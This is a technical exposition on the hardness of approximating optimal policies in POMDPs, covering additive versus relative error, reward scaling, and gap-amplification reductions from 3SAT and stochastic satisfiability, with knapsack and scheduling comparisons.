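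### Policies that are too long or too hard to evaluate

The third premise is that one can evaluate the returned policy in polynomial time. This fails for history-dependent policies because their tables are too long to write down in polynomial time. A circuit that computes the action from the history may be much shorter.

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that if P = PSPACE, every MDP has an optimal history-dependent policy of polynomial size. But a short policy can still be hard to evaluate. Suppose a process shows the planner a series of random bits, then lets it claim or decline a reward of 1. A small circuit can carry out the policy of claiming the reward exactly when the bits satisfy a certain 3SAT formula. The policy's expected reward is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether this is positive is as hard as 3SAT, even though the best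 policy is to claim the reward every time.

The argument also works if the algorithm approximates the value instead of finding a policy. The guarantee makes the output positive exactly when the value is positive, so the output's sign answers the decision problem without evaluating a policy. For history-dependent policies with unrestricted rewards, the policy existence problem is PSPACE-complete, so an ε-approximation of the value would imply P = PSPACE.

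Limiting the planner's memory also avoids the difficulty. A *free finite-memory policy* has a fixed set of memory states and maps each pair of observation and memory state to an action and a new memory state. One can treat it as a stationary policy on a larger process whose states are pairs of an original state and a memory state. Evaluation then takes polynomial time again if the number of memory states is polynomial.

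With one bit of memory, the robot can remember the colour of the last corridor. It starts with the bit set to "green" and turns the key left at a door if the bit is "green" and right if it is "red". This earns 2.5 over four steps, as much as the best history-dependent policy, with a table of only six entries. *My Brain is Full* (2013) reports that finite-memory policies significantly outperform the best stationary policy in many instances. Limiting the memory lowers the complexity from PSPACE-hard to NP-hard but does not make approximation easy. A policy with one memory state is a stationary policy, so when the memory size is part of the input, the problem is at least as hard as the stationary one.

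### When policy existence is easy

The argument proves nothing if the policy existence problem has a fast algorithm, as it does for time-dependent and history-dependent policies when no reward is negative. In that case the problem is NL-complete, where NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. Such a machine guesses a path to a rewarding action one step at a time, storing only the current state and the number of steps taken.

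In the 3SAT construction, a time-dependent policy can answer "true" to x₁ at one step and "false" at the next. It can therefore satisfy the first literal of every clause in turn, so it always wins, even on the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses. In the POMDP for that formula, the best stationary policy has value 0 and the best time-dependent policy has value 1.

Random choices have a similar effect. A stationary policy that tosses a fair coin at every step passes each clause with probability 7/8, so it wins on the unsatisfiable formula with probability (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34. In any POMDP with non-negative rewards, a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability follows every possible path with positive probability. It therefore has positive performance whenever any policy does, and policy existence again only requires finding a path.

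| Policy type | Rewards | Policy existence | What the argument rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| stationary | non-negative or unrestricted | NP-complete | ε-approximation, unless P = NP |
| time-dependent | unrestricted | NP-complete | ε-approximation, unless P = NP |
| history-dependent | unrestricted | PSPACE-complete | ε-approximation of the value, unless P = PSPACE |
| time- or history-dependent | non-negative | NL-complete | nothing |
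| randomised stationary | non-negative | in NL | nothing |

The last two rows do not mean that approximation is easy. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain and another earns 1 with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Both have positive performance, so knowing that a positive policy exists does not help in choosing between them. Lusena and colleagues prove that ε-approximation remains hard for time-dependent and history-dependent policies with non-negative rewards. Their proof uses a different method, which repeats a process many times to widen the gap between good and bad values.

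Approximation is therefore harder than policy existence for these policies. In the history-dependent case, this holds without unproven assumptions, because approximating the value is PSPACE-hard and NL is known to be smaller than PSPACE. In the time-dependent case, it holds unless NL = NP.

In 2012, Vlassis and colleagues listed the complexity of approximation for randomised stationary policies as an open question, since earlier work had covered only deterministic policies. They had proved exact optimisation NP-hard by reduction from the independent set problem on graphs in which every vertex has three neighbours. Each vertex becomes both a state and an action, and choosing an action moves the process to the corresponding state. The policy is a single probability distribution over the actions, and its lowest possible cost is 1/α plus a known constant, where α is the size of the largest independent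 set. The costs for α = 50 and α = 51 differ by no more than 2%, so an algorithm with an error of 10% may be unable to distinguish these cases, although an exact algorithm can.

### Worst cases and typical instances

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for stationary policies fails to meet any given guarantee on infinitely many POMDPs, which may differ between algorithms. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many, a programmer could fix it by storing the correct answers for those in a table. The theorem does not show how common such POMDPs are, or whether they resemble any that people want to solve.

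The POMDPs in the proof are unusual in that the planner gets no reward for partial progress and many states that call for different actions look the same. The number of observations also grows with the size of the formula. If this number is small, exhaustive search is feasible. With ten observations and two actions there are only 1,024 stationary policies, however many states the process has. With a single observation, as Vlassis and colleagues point out, one can try each action in turn.

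Because the stationary policy existence problem is in NP, one can also translate it into a satisfiability problem and run a SAT solver on it. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that solvers can work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. The usefulness of this approach in practice therefore depends on how well the solver handles formulas from a particular planning problem, which an NP-hardness proof does not establish.

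The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has changed little here. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in a time that grows as 2 to the power of n · log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent and a polynomial factor. That is faster than exponential time but far slower than polynomial time. The algorithm does not improve on existing methods for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables. Translating POMDPs would likely add too many as well, since the translation has to encode arithmetic on long numbers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving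 SAT problems.

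## Additive error and the scaling of rewards

An algorithm can also limit the shortfall to a fixed amount instead of a fraction. Write μ for the value of a POMDP and let k be a positive constant. Lusena and colleagues call a polynomial-time algorithm a k-additive approximation if its output v satisfies, on every input,

μ ≥ v ≥ μ − k.

An algorithm that returns a policy must find one with performance at least μ − k. If an algorithm's output can differ from the value by up to k in either direction, subtracting k from it gives a 2k-additive approximation in this one-sided sense.

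In the example of the robot with two doors, always turning the key right earns 0.5 less than the best stationary policy, so it meets an additive error bound of k = 0.5. Adding a constant to every reward does not change this shortfall, because all policies gain equally. The bound also works when policy values are zero or negative. But if every reward becomes ten times as large, the shortfall grows to 5. The same k has to hold for every input, whatever the unit of reward, so the guarantee is much harder to achieve than it looks.

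### Scaling up the rewards

Lusena and colleagues use two facts about POMDPs with non-negative rewards:

1. Multiplying every reward by a number θ > 0 multiplies the performance of every policy by θ, and therefore also the value. Call the new process θM.
2. If the value is positive, one can compute a number δ > 0 that it cannot fall below.

To find δ for a horizon of h steps, let ν be the smallest nonzero transition probability and ζ the smallest nonzero reward. A policy with positive performance has some chance of reaching a rewarded action within the horizon. The path to that action has at most h transitions, so its probability is at least ν^h, and the action earns at least ζ. No other path can cancel this gain, because no reward is negative. Hence

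δ = ν^h · ζ.

With a discount factor β, the bound becomes (βν)^h · ζ. For an infinite discounted horizon, the number of states replaces h, since a path to a reward need not visit any state twice.

Suppose A is a k-additive approximation. Choose θ > k/δ and run A on θM. If μ = 0, the value of θM is also 0, so the output cannot be positive. If μ > 0, the output is at least θμ − k ≥ θδ − k > 0. Checking whether the output is positive therefore solves the policy existence problem. This result is Theorem 3.1 of Lusena and colleagues.

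For stationary policies, policy existence with non-negative rewards is NP-complete, so a k-additive approximation exists only if P = NP. The 3SAT construction shows this more directly. Its policies earn either 0 or 1, so raising the reward of 1 to 6 is enough for k = 5. For time-dependent and history-dependent policies, however, the same problem is easy, so the theorem does not show that additive approximation is hard.

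A larger θ gives a stronger result. To achieve a relative error of ε, choose θ > k/(εδ). Then εθμ ≥ εθδ > k, and so

A(θM) ≥ θμ − k > (1 − ε)θμ.

Dividing the output by θ gives a number between (1 − ε)μ and μ, so a k-additive approximation gives a PTAS for the value. Lusena and colleagues prove that ε-approximation is hard for all three policy types, so k-additive approximation is hard for those policies too.

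Suppose ν = 1/2, h = 10 and ζ = 1, so that δ = 1/1,024. With k = 5, deciding whether the value is positive requires θ above 5 × 1,024 = 5,120. Keeping the relative error within 10% requires θ above 5 × 1,024/0.1 = 51,200. If θ = 51,201 and the value is the smallest possible, 1/1,024, the scaled value is just over 50 and the output is at least 45, or 90% of the scaled value. If the value is 2, the scaled value is 102,402, and an error of 5 is only about 0.005% of the scaled value.

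In this example, the scaling adds 16 binary digits to each reward. In a process with n states, n steps and n-digit probabilities, θ has roughly n² digits, which is still polynomial. Lusena and colleagues normally limit rewards to n digits, but padding the process with unreachable states makes room for longer numbers without changing the horizon.

### From a fixed error to an exact value

The running time of this PTAS depends on ε only through the length of θ, which grows with log(1/ε). A scheme this fast can find the exact answer, as in the case of integer optima.

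In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) put all transition probabilities over a common denominator D. The probability of a path with h transitions is then a multiple of 1/D^h. If the rewards are integers, the performance of every deterministic policy, measured by expected reward, is therefore a multiple of 1/C, where C = D^h. They show that C has only polynomially many digits when the horizon is written in unary.

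Combining this bound with the scaling argument gives a result that Lusena and colleagues do not state. If θ > kC, running the k-additive approximation on θM and dividing the output by θ gives a number less than 1/C below the value of M. Rounding that number up to a multiple of 1/C gives the value exactly. For finite horizons, a k-additive approximation of the value therefore exists only if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the value exactly. The derivation does not need δ, so it also covers negative rewards.

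In the numerical example, C = 1,024 if the rewards are integers. Any θ above 5,120 is enough to determine the exact value, so the run with θ = 51,201, chosen to get within 10%, already does so. Allowing an error of a million instead of 5 would add about 18 binary digits to θ and would not make the problem any easier to solve in polynomial time.

The argument also applies to resource limits. Suppose an algorithm solves the knapsack problem, which asks for the most profitable set of items within a weight limit B, but may exceed the limit by up to a fixed amount ε. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that when the weights and B are integers and ε is below 1, a total of at most B + ε is also at most B, so the algorithm never exceeds the limit. For larger ε, multiplying the weights and the limit by 2ε, rounded up to an integer, has the same effect.

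### From a PTAS back to a fixed error

Lusena and colleagues prove (Corollary 3.2) that, for POMDPs with non-negative rewards in flat representation, the value μ has a k-additive approximation if and only if it has a PTAS. One direction follows from the scaling argument. For the other, they run the PTAS with ε = 1/2 to get a number v with μ/2 ≤ v ≤ μ. If v = 0, then μ = 0. Otherwise they run the PTAS again with ε < k/(2v). Since μ ≤ 2v, the error is at most εμ < k.

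This is accurate enough, but it may take too long. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Approximation Algorithms I* (2009) gives the usual definition, under which a PTAS must run in polynomial time for each fixed ε. Here ε depends on the input and can be exponentially small. With 100 states and rewards of 100 binary digits, v may be 2⁹⁹, and for k = 5 the second run needs an ε below 4 × 10⁻³⁰. An FPTAS that takes n/ε steps would then need about 2.5 × 10³¹ steps, or 800 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A PTAS that takes n^(1/ε) steps would need far longer. The proof works for an FPTAS if the value never exceeds some polynomial in n, because 1/ε is then polynomial too.

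Whether the corollary holds in general depends on how one reads the paper's definition of a PTAS. Lusena and colleagues describe a single algorithm that receives a POMDP M and ε and runs "in time polynomial in the size of M". Taken literally, this allows no extra time for a smaller ε, so the second run is fast. The proof also works if the running time may grow polynomially with log(1/ε), since k/(2v) has only polynomially many digits. But either reading would make a PTAS a stronger requirement than an FPTAS, which may take time polynomial in 1/ε. Lusena and colleagues remark that all the schemes they construct are FPTASs and that they leave the dependence on 1/ε unanalysed, which suggests they had the usual definitions in mind.

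They add that the equivalence holds for any optimisation problem that satisfies the two facts listed above. The knapsack problem satisfies both. Multiplying all profits by θ multiplies the best total by θ, and the best total is at least the smallest positive profit of an item that fits. The problem also has an FPTAS, which rounds the profits, but it has no k-additive approximation unless P = NP.

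To see why, consider a weight limit of 10 and three items:

| Selection | Weight | Profit | Profit × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 54 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| B and C | 10 | 11 | 66 |

The best selection is B and C. An algorithm with an additive error of 5 may return A, or even B alone. If all profits are multiplied by six, the algorithm must return a selection worth at least 61, and only B and C together qualify.

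In general, multiplying the integer profits by k + 1 and running the k-additive approximation gives an optimal solution. Measured in the original profits, the solution's total is at most k/(k + 1) below the optimum. Both totals are integers, so a difference of less than 1 must be 0. MIT OpenCourseWare gives this proof and notes that it extends to any combinatorial optimisation problem with a linear objective. In *Approximation Algorithms*, Khan multiplies by 2k instead, which leaves an error of at most 1/2.

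Neither set of lecture notes discusses POMDPs, but together the knapsack results refute the general version of the corollary under the usual definitions, assuming P ≠ NP. They also undermine an inference that Lusena and colleagues draw from the corollary, that a problem without a k-additive approximation has no PTAS. For instance, the hardness of approximating succinctly represented MDPs within a fixed amount does not by itself rule out a PTAS for them. The opposite inference, that a problem without an ε-approximation has no k-additive approximation, is sound because it depends only on the scaling argument.

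For the finite-horizon POMDP problems that Lusena and colleagues prove hard, the equivalence holds for a different reason. They show that the stationary and time-dependent values have an ε-approximation if and only if P = NP, and the history-dependent value if and only if P = PSPACE. If the classes are equal, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the value exactly and so meet both guarantees. If they differ, there is no ε-approximation, hence no PTAS and no k-additive approximation. The two notions can differ only for a restricted class of POMDPs that has a PTAS but no polynomial-time exact algorithm.

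### Problems that cannot be scaled

Some NP-hard problems have a k-additive approximation. Khan's example is colouring the vertices of a planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing edges) so that neighbours have different colours. Four colours are always enough, and it is easy to check whether two are. Deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete, but an algorithm that uses four colours whenever two are too few uses at most one more than necessary. The scaling argument fails here because there is no way to multiply the number of colours needed; for example, two separate copies of a graph need no more colours than one.

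The graph in an independent set problem has no numbers to multiply, but copying it does work as a form of scaling. Khan takes k + 1 separate copies of the graph, which makes the largest independent set k + 1 times as large. A k-additive approximation falls at most k vertices short of the maximum in total, so in at least one copy it finds a largest independent set.

Rewards cannot be scaled freely in planning problems that require them to stay within a fixed range. The standard example is the probability of reaching a goal, where the planner receives 1 on first reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so the value is at most 1. If the reward were θ, the value would no longer be a probability, and the guarantees of an algorithm for goal probabilities would not apply. Lusena and colleagues acknowledge that criteria with fixed bounds give different results.

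For such problems, a guarantee with k = 1 is worthless because the output 0 always meets it. The useful goal is an additive scheme, which comes within any chosen ε of the value. This is easier to achieve than a PTAS. An algorithm with relative error ε falls short by at most εμ, which is no more than ε when μ ≤ 1, so every PTAS is also an additive scheme. An additive scheme may not be a PTAS, because an error of ε can be large relative to μ when μ is small.

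Suppose a robot has one attempt at a lock whose code consists of n random binary digits. Its chance of success is 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 50, an algorithm that estimates this chance as 0 has an additive error of less than a quadrillionth but a relative error of 1. Whether the error matters depends on the reward for opening the lock. If the reward were 2⁵⁰, a robot that did not try would forgo an expected reward of 1. When the value is known to be at least some constant c, the distinction between additive and relative error largely disappears, because an additive error of cε is then a relative error of at most ε.

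Even with a fixed range, there is no additive scheme for the best stationary policy unless P = NP. The 3SAT construction stays within the range from 0 to 1, and an approximation with any additive error below 1 would be enough to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

Other hardness proofs cover only tiny errors. Brice and colleagues show that approximating the history-dependent value within an additive ε is PSPACE-hard, using formulas with p variables and ε = 2^(−p/2), which is about one millionth for 40 variables. Their proof does not exclude an algorithm with an error of 0.01. For POMDPs in which only a limited number of states share an observation, Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko found that one can approximate the probability of reaching a goal within a fixed additive error. Lusena and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their own results, which assume no such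 limit.

If the range restricts only the reward at each step, rewards can still be scaled in a weaker way: running a process θ times in a row multiplies its value by θ without increasing any single reward. The description and the horizon also grow by a factor of about θ, so θ has to be polynomial. A k-additive approximation could then reach an error of ε with about k/ε repetitions. This would give an additive scheme with running time polynomial in 1/ε, but repetition would not provide the exponentially large factors that exact solutions may require.

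### ε-optimal policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from experience, error is usually measured additively. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) calls a policy ε-optimal if its expected total reward is at least that of an optimal policy minus ε. An ε-approximation instead bounds the error as a fraction of the optimal reward. If the optimal reward is 0.05, a policy that earns nothing is 0.1-optimal, but it is not an ε-approximation for any ε below 1.

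The definition is informative only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult* normalises the total reward, while a more common assumption limits the reward at each step. If each of 100 steps can earn up to 1, the total can reach 100, and an error of 0.1 is a thousandth of the range, compared with a tenth if the total is at most 1. Running times must therefore be converted before they are compared. In this example, a bound proportional to 1/ε² under the per-step limit becomes 10,000 times smaller for the same ε when the total is normalised, because an error of ε in the normalised total corresponds to 100ε in the original one.

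*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an additive approximation scheme for a planning problem that is hard to solve exactly. The planner knows the MDP, makes K attempts of H steps each, and is scored only on its best attempt, as when a language model writes several programs and only the best one counts. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The best action can depend on the highest total from earlier attempts and on the total so far in the current one. The number of possible totals can be exponential in H. For example, if one action at each step h earns 2⁻ʰ and another earns 0, every sequence of choices gives a different total.

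The scheme rounds the rewards to a grid with spacing κ and solves the rounded problem exactly. This loses at most 2κH in expected score. For H = 10 and an error of 0.1, the spacing is 0.005, which gives 200 reward levels. With S states and A actions, the running time is of order K · S² · A · H⁵/ε². Poiani and colleagues call this a fully polynomial approximation scheme, but the guarantee is additive, so it is not an FPTAS in the relative-error sense.

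They also prove that exact planning is hard by reducing Subset-Sum to it. Subset-Sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target. The reduction depends on distinguishing values that differ by an exponentially small amount. If the difference were only polynomially small, their scheme could detect it and so solve Subset-Sum in polynomial time.

An additive scheme for rewards between 0 and 1 does not provide an efficient k-additive approximation for arbitrarily large rewards. If the rewards lie between 0 and R, getting an error of at most ε means dividing them by R and running the scheme with an error of ε/R, which multiplies the running time by R². If R has 50 binary digits, this factor is about 2¹⁰⁰.

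### Errors that grow with the rewards

Instead of restricting the rewards, one can let the permitted error grow with them. Buchem, Rohwedder and colleagues (2020), in *Additive Approximation Schemes for Load Balancing Problems*, define an additive approximation scheme by the condition

|result − optimum| ≤ ε · h,

where h is a suitable quantity computed from the input, such as the largest number in it. (It is unrelated to the horizon h above.) If all the numbers double, h doubles too, so scaling gains nothing. *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization* (2022) gives the knapsack problem as an example. Its FPTAS is also an additive scheme when h is the largest profit of an item, although no k-additive approximation exists unless P = NP.

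Such a scheme can be stronger than a PTAS if h is much smaller than the optimum. Suppose a set of machines needs at least 100 hours for a set of jobs, none longer than an hour. A relative error of 1% allows an extra hour, but if h is the length of the longest job, an additive error of 1% of h allows at most 36 seconds. Buchem and colleagues needed a new method to achieve this, because the usual PTAS rounds the length of every job and the rounding errors add up to more than the allowed additive error.

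An additive scheme can also exist where no relative guarantee is possible. Suppose we want to minimise the difference in load between the busiest and least busy machines. Jobs of lengths 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 fit on two machines with a load of 6 each, so the smallest difference is 0. Giving each job in turn to the less busy machine produces loads of 7 and 5. This difference of 2 is less than the length of the longest job, but any relative guarantee would require a difference of exactly 0. Deciding whether a difference of 0 is possible is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can give a relative guarantee unless P = NP. Buchem and colleagues give a scheme whose additive error is at most ε times the length of the longest job.

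The same definition covers both ways of normalising rewards in planning. For n steps with rewards between 0 and R, h is R if the bound is on the reward per step and nR if it is on the total. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the permitted error is R/100 under the per-step bound and 10R under the total bound, which is the most the planner can earn in ten steps.

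## Policies with memory: hardness of approximation by repetition

Policy existence is easy for time-dependent and history-dependent policies when no reward is negative. Lusena and colleagues use gap amplification to prove that approximation is still hard. They start from a process whose value is slightly higher for satisfiable formulas than for unsatisfiable ones, and chain many copies of it until the difference is large.

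### Checking one random clause

For time-dependent policies, the proof uses unobservable MDPs, in which the planner knows only the time. Given a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, the process first picks a clause uniformly at random, and the planner does not learn which. Over the next n steps, the planner assigns values to x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in order. If one of these values satisfies the chosen clause, the process ends in a state T and the planner receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it ends in an error state F and the planner receives a reward of 0.

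A policy is now an assignment. Each variable's value is chosen at the same step for every clause, so a time-dependent policy can no longer give a variable different values in different clauses. The policy succeeds with probability equal to the fraction of clauses that its assignment satisfies, so the value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m if it is not.

After an answer satisfies the clause, the process passes through waiting states until the planner has given all n answers, so every run takes exactly n + 1 steps. If successful runs ended early, they would enter the next copy at different times, and the planner could not tell which variable it was setting.

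A single copy proves little about the hardness of approximation. If every clause has three different variables, setting the variables one at a time by the averaging method described earlier satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses, so the method gives a policy with a relative error of at most 1/8 for every such process.

### Chaining m² copies

Lusena and colleagues connect m² copies so that state T of each copy is the initial state of the next. All copies share the error state, and only the last copy gives a reward, so the planner earns nothing if it fails in any copy.

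If the formula is satisfiable, the planner can repeat a satisfying assignment in every copy and earn 1. If it is unsatisfiable, the planner may try a different assignment in each copy, but every assignment leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, and each copy draws a new clause. The probability of passing a copy is therefore at most 1 − 1/m, whatever happened before. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x),

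value ≤ (1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m).

Suppose a formula has ten clauses, each with three different variables. Assignments satisfy 8.75 of them on average, so some assignment satisfies at least nine. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the best assignment satisfies exactly nine, and the values are as follows.

| Copies | Value if satisfiable | Value if unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 |
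| 22 | 1 | 0.098 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.000027 |

With 100 copies, the value for an unsatisfiable formula is below e^(−10), about 0.000045. An algorithm with ε = 0.9 must return a policy that earns at least 0.1 when the formula is satisfiable, and no policy can earn that much when the formula is unsatisfiable. Evaluating the returned policy therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. If the formula has five variables, the chain has about 5,600 states and every run ends within 600 steps, so the horizon is long enough.

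For ε = 0.9 and ten clauses, 22 copies would be enough. Using m² copies lets the same construction work for every ε below 1, because e^(−m) is smaller than 1 − ε once m is large enough. An algorithm can look up the answers for the finitely many formulas that are too short for this to hold. Lusena and colleagues therefore conclude in Theorem 4.7 that the best time-dependent policy for an unobservable MDP has an ε-approximation if and only if P = NP. The same therefore holds for POMDPs. The construction also rules out guarantees that weaken quickly as the input grows, since an algorithm that always achieved more than a fraction e^(−m) of the optimal value would solve 3SAT.

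With a discount factor β, the final reward must be larger to offset the delay, so Lusena and colleagues multiply it by β^(−m²(n+1)). For 600 steps and β = 0.95, this factor is about 2.3 × 10¹³, which takes only 45 binary digits to write.

The proof relies only on the NP-completeness of 3SAT. Håstad's much deeper theorem shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Using it would allow a shorter chain. For ε = 0.9, 18 copies would be enough, however many clauses the formula has.

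A single copy is also enough to prove that policy existence is hard when rewards may be negative. If success earns 1 and an error earns −m, the value is 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most (1 − 1/m) − 1 = −1/m for an unsatisfiable one. The penalty is essential because it makes the sign of the value depend on whether the formula is satisfiable. In their appendix, Lusena and colleagues print the construction for this decision problem with rewards of m and 0 only, which makes the value positive for every formula.

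### Stochastic satisfiability

In an unobservable MDP, the history gives the planner no information except the time. Theorem 4.7 therefore implies that the history-dependent value has no ε-approximation unless P = NP. Theorem 4.11 of Lusena and colleagues is stronger because it rules out an ε-approximation whenever P ≠ PSPACE, even if P = NP.

The proof replaces 3SAT with stochastic satisfiability (SSAT), a PSPACE-complete problem. An instance has the form

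∃x₁ R x₂ ∃x₃ R x₄ … φ,

where φ is an ordinary formula. A player sets the variables marked ∃ and a fair coin sets those marked R, in the order shown. The player sees all earlier values before each choice. The question is whether some strategy makes φ true with probability greater than 1/2.

Let φ be (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), which is true when the two variables differ. If the coin sets x₁ first, the player can choose the opposite value for x₂ and win. If the player must set x₁ before the coin sets x₂, every strategy wins with probability exactly 1/2, so the answer is "no".

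The winning probability may be extremely close to 1/2. With 50 coin tosses, a single outcome out of 2⁵⁰ can change the answer from "no" to "yes", and an approximation algorithm need not detect such a small difference. The proof therefore needs instances in which the player either almost always wins or almost always loses.

Shamir's 1992 proof that IP = PSPACE provides such instances. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a randomised polynomial-time verifier that the answer is "yes". In Shamir's protocol, the prover makes claims about polynomials and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim is unlikely to survive the tests. The verifier's random choices become the R variables, the prover's replies become the ∃ variables, and φ expresses the verifier's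 final check. For every problem in PSPACE and every constant c ≥ 1, this yields SSAT instances with a gap:

- If the answer is "yes", some strategy wins with probability greater than 1 − 2^(−c).
- If the answer is "no", every strategy wins with probability less than 2^(−c).

In the 1990s, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues had already used IP = PSPACE in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* to prove that stochastic problems are hard to approximate. They also widened gaps by copying, for example in a problem where a traveller crosses a network whose arcs may fail along the way. The basic network encodes a stochastic formula with m clauses. If the traveller's choices satisfy k of them, the probability of reaching the destination is about 1 − 2/e + k/(me), which is 0.63 if all clauses are satisfied and 0.60 if 90% are. Copies in series alone would push both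 probabilities towards 0, so they also put copies in parallel, which gives the traveller more attempts. Alternating the two arrangements pushes the higher probability towards 1 and the lower one towards 0.

### A process that remembers one variable

A POMDP in flat representation cannot simply play the SSAT game and then evaluate φ. It would have to remember the values of all n variables, which takes 2ⁿ states, or more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. Lusena and colleagues instead make the planner repeat the values and let the process check one of them. Each round of their process has three stages:

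1. **Storage.** In one step, the process stores a random variable and a random value for it. All 2n combinations are equally likely, and the planner does not see the choice.
2. **Assignment.** Over n steps, the variables receive their values. The planner sets the ∃ variables, random transitions set the R variables, and the planner observes every value. If the stored variable receives a different value from the stored one, the round ends without a reward.
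3. **Checking.** The process goes through φ literal by literal, as in the reduction for stationary policies, and the planner has to give the value of each variable again. If these answers satisfy φ, the planner earns 2. If an answer for the stored variable differs from the stored value, the process enters a "penalty box", a state with no reward that it never leaves.

The stored value matches the value from the assignment stage with probability 1/2, so half of all runs reach the checking stage. The reward of 2 offsets this, so a planner that repeats the values faithfully has an expected reward equal to its probability of winning the SSAT game.

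Such a planner has to remember n values, but the process needs to distinguish only the 2n combinations in storage, or 200 for n = 100. Because the process stores so little, a planner can cheat. Suppose it sets x₇ to "true" in the assignment stage and later answers "false" because that satisfies a clause. The process detects the change only if x₇ is the stored variable. Cheating can therefore earn as much as ½ · 2 · (1 − 1/n) = 1 − 1/n in a single round, or 0.99 for n = 100. With c = 4, an honest planner in a "yes" instance may earn only a little more than 0.9375, so the value of one round does not separate "yes" instances from "no" instances.

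### Making cheating unprofitable

The remedy is again to chain copies, but each round now has its own reward. The run continues after a round without a reward and ends only when it enters the penalty box.

A planner that cheats in every round enters the penalty box with probability at least 1/(2n) per round, because half of the runs reach the checking stage and at least one of the n possible stored variables reveals the cheating. It lasts at most 2n rounds on average and earns less than 1 per round, so its expected total stays below 2n however long the chain is. An honest planner in a "yes" instance earns more than 1 − 2^(−c) in every round.

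A planner may also cheat only occasionally, for example after unlucky coin tosses. Lusena and colleagues prove by induction that in a "no" instance with k rounds, no policy earns more than

k · 2^(−c) + 2n.

For one round the bound holds because the value is at most 1. Suppose it holds for k rounds, and add a round at the start. Let q be the fraction of coin outcomes after which the planner cheats in this new round. Honest play contributes at most 2^(−c) to the round's expected reward and cheating at most q(1 − 1/n). The probability of continuing is at most 1 − q/(2n). The total is therefore at most

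2^(−c) + q(1 − 1/n) + (1 − q/(2n)) · (k · 2^(−c) + 2n).

The gain from cheating is less than q, and the expected future loss is at least q/(2n) · 2n = q. Cheating thus never raises the total above (k + 1) · 2^(−c) + 2n, the bound for k + 1 rounds.

We still need to choose c and k. For a relative error of ε, c must satisfy 2^c > (2 − ε)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.9, the right-hand side is 11, so c = 4 is enough. The table compares the two cases for n = 100.

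| Rounds | Value in a "yes" instance (more than) | 10% of that value | Value in a "no" instance (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 937.5 | 93.75 | 262.5 |
| 6,400 | 6,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 9,375 | 937.5 | 825 |
| 100,000 | 93,750 | 9,375 | 6,450 |

With 10,000 rounds, an algorithm that guarantees 10% of the value outputs more than 937.5 for a "yes" instance and at most 825 for a "no" instance. The required number of rounds grows linearly with n, so the construction takes polynomial time. Therefore, the history-dependent value has an ε-approximation if and only if P = PSPACE.

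Repetition plays a smaller role here than in the chain for time-dependent policies, because the gap between winning and losing comes from c. The extra rounds only make the term 2n small relative to the total. Its share of the total shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so polynomially many rounds can rule out guarantees that weaken polynomially with n, but not exponentially weak ones. The chain of unobservable MDPs still gives NP-hardness for exponentially weak guarantees.

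The construction also implies that even a fixed additive error of 0.2 is PSPACE-hard to achieve, though Lusena and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. No run earns more than 2k in total, so dividing all rewards by 2k keeps the total between 0 and 1. With 10,000 rounds, the value is then either above 0.468 or at most 0.042, and an algorithm with an additive error of 0.2 could tell these cases apart. The hardness result of Brice and colleagues described earlier covers only exponentially small errors. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, credit Lusena and colleagues with the hardness of relative error and a 2022 paper by Golowich and colleagues with the hardness of additive error. They study observations informative enough to make additive approximation feasible.

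Approximation is also in PSPACE, even in a more demanding version of the problem. Brice and colleagues consider a planner that does not know which of n initial states it starts from and must do well even from the worst one. The planner may need to choose at random between several deterministic policies, but they show that n policies are enough. Their procedure guesses these policies one action at a time and stores only their expected payoffs, which fit in polynomial memory even though the policies do not.

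### Positive values that reveal nothing

In both constructions, the value is positive for every formula whose clauses each have three different variables. In the chain for time-dependent policies, any assignment that satisfies at least one clause has some chance of passing every copy. In the process with a stored variable, a planner can guess that the stored variable is x₁, answer consistently for x₁, and satisfy each clause through one of the other variables, answering inconsistently for those where necessary. The planner earns a reward if the guess is right.

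The policy existence problem therefore has the answer "yes" whether or not the formula is satisfiable. An approximation algorithm would reveal satisfiability only through the magnitude of the value it returns, not through its sign.

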